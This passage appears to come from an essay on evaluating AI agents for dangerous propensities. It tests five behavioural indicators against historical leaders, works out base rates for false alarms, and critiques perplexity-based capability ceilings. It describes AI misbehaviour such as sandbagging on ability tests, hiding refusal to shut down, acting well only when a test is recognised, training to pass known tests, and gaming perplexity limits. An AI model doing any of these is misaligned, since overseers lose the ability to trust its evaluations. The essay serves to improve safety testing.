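Several entries are debatable. Outsiders could see what the Khmer Rouge did in the areas it held, but hardly any knew that Pol Pot led it. Mao's entry for Harm is a mass killing, with around 700,000 executions by the party's own count, so the warning came too late to save those victims.

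Suppose that two clear positives raise the alarm. Stalin has four, Hitler and Pol Pot three each, Mao two and Washington one, so the rule catches the four malign leaders and clears Washington. Dropping one indicator at a time shows which of them the result depends on:

| Indicator dropped | Malign leaders missed |
|---|---|
| Deception | None |
| Power | None |
| Correction | Mao |
| Harm | Mao |
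| Inconsistency | None |

Correction, Harm and Inconsistency would be enough to sort all five men correctly. If one positive were enough to raise an alarm, only Correction and Inconsistency would be needed. These histories therefore give no reason to keep Deception or Power in a minimal set.

There are other reasons to keep Deception and Power. The Deception row is mostly blank because people at the time didn't detect the successful lies. Testers can detect more of a machine's lies, since MASK compares a model's statements with its beliefs. Deception also makes every other result less trustworthy. Power determines how much damage all the other tendencies can do. It is also easier to judge in an AI agent than in a revolutionary, because the agent usually has a written task that shows what it was supposed to control.

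The Harm row has the opposite problem, because every man in the table is positive, as most wartime commanders would be. Counting harm as only one mark against Washington may suit a test for future dictators, but the people he enslaved would have good reason to object.

The rule of two positives also fails for Wilhelm Keitel, who isn't in the table. He signed criminal orders as Hitler's chief of staff, but he was loyal and obedient. He didn't deceive Hitler, seize power from him or resist his corrections. He would probably test positive only on Harm, so the rule would pass him. An AI agent that does whatever a malicious user asks is dangerous in the same way. A sensible test would therefore report the five results separately and treat a severe enough result on Harm as disqualifying by itself, even if that also disqualified some admired historical figures.

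Five cases chosen in hindsight can't validate any list. All four malign leaders had belonged to a political party that some government had banned, and Washington had not, so this single question separates them perfectly. It would also have flagged Nelson Mandela. If an irrelevant yes-or-no trait is equally likely to be true or false of each man, its chance of matching the pattern of four against one is

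(1/2)⁵ = 1/32

Someone who tried 100 such traits would expect about three to fit. The table can rule out an indicator, but one that fits the table still has to predict the conduct of agents not used to choose the list.

### How much a positive result shows

Even a well-validated indicator produces many false alarms when dangerous agents are rare. Suppose that the base rate is one dangerous agent in 100 and that each indicator gives the right answer 90% of the time for both kinds of agent. Of 10,000 agents, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are harmless. One indicator flags 90 of the dangerous agents and 990 of the harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged agent is dangerous is

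90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 8%

A second indicator, independent of the first, is positive for 81 of those 90 dangerous agents and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, which raises the chance that a flagged agent is dangerous to 45%. A third is positive for about 73 of the remaining dangerous agents and 10 of the harmless ones, which raises the chance to 88%. However, requiring all three positive results means that about 27 of the 100 dangerous agents go undetected.

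These figures assume that errors on one indicator are unrelated to errors on another. In practice they often overlap. An agent that conceals its refusal to shut down has shown both Deception and Correction in a single act. If the same AI grader marks every transcript, it may misread the same harmless joke five times. Suppose that half the time the second and third indicators simply repeat the first one's answer, and otherwise work independently. Then:

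| Positive results | Chance of danger, independent indicators | Chance of danger, overlapping indicators |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8% | 8% |
| Two | 45% | 14% |
| Three | 88% | 21% |

Positive results on three overlapping indicators are much weaker evidence of unwanted behaviour than positive results on two independent ones. Testers can reduce the overlap by using different scenarios and graders for each indicator, and they can measure the remaining overlap by testing agents whose conduct they already know.

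A rule that asks for any two positives out of five is also weaker than it sounds, since harmless agents get five chances to set off an alarm. With independent indicators, the results for the same 10,000 agents would be:

| Alarm requires at least | Dangerous agents flagged, of 100 | Harmless agents flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flagged agents that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two positives | 100 | 806 | 11% |
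| Three positives | 99 | 85 | 54% |
| Four positives | 92 | 5 | 95% |

The rule that sorted the five rulers neatly would be wrong about nearly nine in ten of the agents it flagged. That may still be acceptable if a mistaken response does little harm. Lenin's proposal to move Stalin, for example, would have done so little harm if mistaken that it was worth following at an 8% risk of disaster, or even a 1% risk. Deleting a model that took months to train, or publicly calling a person malevolent, needs better evidence. Two positive results could lead to more testing and less access, and four to a refusal.

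Nobody knows what fraction of AI systems are dangerous. If it were one in ten, a single positive test result would mean a 50% chance of danger, but if it were one in a thousand, the chance would be less than 1%. A million copies of one model share most of their tendencies, so they count as closer to one agent than to a million in estimates of how rare dangerous agents are.

### A ceiling on ability

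Ability tests still matter here because an agent's abilities limit how much harm it could do. A model that can't design a pathogen won't release one, whatever its tendencies. The EU code uses ability partly in this way, letting a developer skip some of the required work, including independent outside testing, if a new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks than a reference model already judged safe. But the code also requires no known difference in propensities or other characteristics that would materially raise the risk. This second condition is sound, though a developer that doesn't look for such differences won't know of any.

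A low score on an ability test is reassuring only if the system was trying. The code therefore tells developers to draw out a model's best performance and to guard against models that underperform on purpose. A test meant to show that a system's ability is below some limit also depends on the system's propensity to hide its ability, because a system that did so would pass even if it exceeded the limit.

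In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a ceiling for the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens,

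log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(next token | tokens so far)

A perfect predictor would score 0. A score of 0.7 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain at each step as someone guessing a coin toss, because e^0.7 ≈ 2. Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, and says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some concrete milestone.

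Progress towards that range has sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Models would have taken about eleven months to cross a range 0.02 wide at the old rate, and would take about seven weeks at the new one.

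On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

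The comparison of perplexity with IQ is apt, and it shows that a measure of ability can leave out conduct. The Nuremberg defendants' IQ scores were a poor guide to which of them had done the worst things. Perplexity is an even poorer guide to a model's conduct, because developers measure it before most of that conduct has formed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. In that stage, rewards teach a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Two models from the same pretraining run could therefore have identical perplexity and behave as differently as agents A and B.

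Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, summarised in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Loss doesn't capture the progress models make in reinforcement learning. Developers could also make the loss worse without making the model weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

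Anthropic's combined ability scores for four OpenAI models show how much the measure can miss:

| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Ability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's published figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 might therefore have allowed the progress between the two.

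Comparing losses between companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one company's model divides a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, while another's divides it into 1,820 with an average loss of 0.50. Both totals are 910, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the second looks far closer to the limit. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this distortion.

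Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass whatever the limit. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods and save them until the limit is relaxed. They still think the proposal would help, because a real standard that people can improve is better than none.

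That seems right, as long as nobody mistakes a ceiling for a test of character. In the first section's example, a ceiling that cut the possible damage from 1,000 units to 100 would reduce the expected damage from agent B from 500 units to 50. That is a large benefit, but B would remain 500 times as dangerous as A. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this by tying each limit to progress in monitoring. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would make a better ceiling, but none of them would show whether a model that could evade monitoring tends to do so.

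### Training against the list

Once developers know the five indicators, they can train their models to do well on them. This is useful if a model trained to accept correction also accepts it in ordinary work. But the model may learn only to pass the test, and a good score on one test can hide other harmful behaviour, as it did with the repaired Llama model.

Keeping test examples private helps up to a point. MASK keeps 500 of its 1,500 examples private to help detect models trained on the public ones. But the private examples use the same six kinds of pressure as the public ones, so a model that had learned to resist those six might pass all 500 and still lie in some other situation. Testers need new kinds of situations as well as new examples of familiar ones, as Anthropic learned from Mythos 5.

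The names of the indicators can stay public while the scenarios change. A developer then knows that testers will look for retaliation against critics, but not whether the critic will be a customer, a colleague or another AI agent. Testers can also compare results on old, published scenarios with results on new, private ones. If a model breaks the rules in 1% of the published scenarios and 6% of equally tempting private ones, the gap suggests that it has learned to behave well in the published scenarios more than in general. Outside testers should write at least some of the private scenarios, because a company that writes both the training and the test may overlook the same problems in both.

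### What a clean result is worth

If the five indicators were independent and 90% accurate, a clean sheet would be almost conclusive, since only one dangerous agent in 100,000 would get through. But all five tests can fail together if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that 40% of dangerous agents do recognise it and behave perfectly throughout. The chance of a clean sheet is then about 40% for a dangerous agent. For a harmless one it is 59%, because five tests with 10% false alarms will often produce at least one. With a base rate of 1%, the chance that an agent with a clean sheet is dangerous is

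(0.01 × 0.40) / (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.59) ≈ 0.7%

Five clean results have lowered the risk only from 1% to 0.7%, which is about as much reassurance as the high ability score gave in the first section. More scenarios of the same kind would not help much, because the agent would recognise those as tests too. Observing the agent when it doesn't suspect a test would help far more.

A test result would be more useful than a bare "pass" if it listed the model's version, its tools and permissions, the number and kinds of scenarios, and the violations that testers found. It would expire when the developer retrained the model or gave it more power. Once the model was in use, real incidents would have to count against it, whatever its test results. The EU code already asks developers to report serious incidents to regulators within two days if a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure,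 five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.
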